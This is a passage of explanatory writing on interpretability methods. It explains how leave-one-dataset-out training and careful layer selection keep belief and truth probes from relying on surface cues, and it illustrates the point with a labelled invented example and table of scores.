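Leave-one-dataset-out training avoids this. Researchers train the probe on all but one dataset, test it on the one they left out, and repeat this for each dataset. In *The Confidence Manifold*, training on three datasets and testing on another raised Mistral-7B's transfer scores by 42 points on science questions and 33 on common-sense questions, compared with training on TruthfulQA alone. The gains for older GPT-2 models were at most about 5 points, so more varied training data isn't always enough.

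An invented example shows what to look for. A probe predicts whether a character's belief is false, and there are three datasets:

- In "Sight", the character either sees the object being moved or "does not see" it.
- In "Exit", the character either stays in the room or leaves before the move, and no story contains "not".
- In "Twist", a character with a true belief "does not see" the move but hears about it later. A character with a false belief sees the move, but somebody then secretly puts the object back.

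| Trained on (invented scores) | Tested on Sight | Tested on Exit | Tested on Twist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sight | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Exit | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Twist | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| The other two datasets | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| All three datasets | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 |

Each probe performs very well on the dataset it was trained on. The Sight probe scores 0.10 on Twist, which shows that it relies heavily on something whose meaning reverses there. The word "not" is the obvious candidate, and the same probe is close to chance on Exit, where the word doesn't appear. The Exit probe is close to chance on both Sight and Twist, perhaps because it detects people leaving.

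The leave-one-dataset-out scores in the fourth row average 0.50, but the score on Exit is 0.86. Sight and Twist pair "not" with opposite labels, so a probe trained on both can't rely on the word alone, and what it learns instead also works on Exit. In the other two cases, "not" still predicts the label in one of the training datasets, and the probe learns it again. Leaving a dataset out helps only if the cue predicts different labels in the remaining ones, so researchers should choose datasets with different biases instead of just adding more.

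The 0.86 would be good evidence that the probe doesn't rely on the cues in this example. It wouldn't show that the probe detects beliefs rather than outdated records, because every item in the three datasets involves a person. Testing that would require a column for a set of stories about photographs.

The choice of layer or attention head can also favour a surface cue. Zhu and colleagues chose heads for steering by their probes' accuracy on the same task, which could select the heads that best encode that task's quirks. Sturgeon and colleagues chose layers 30 and 56 of Llama 3.3 70B partly by how well their truth probes did on datasets left out of training. A belief study that did this would need another dataset for the final test, because a layer chosen for its score on one dataset will tend to score higher there than elsewhere.
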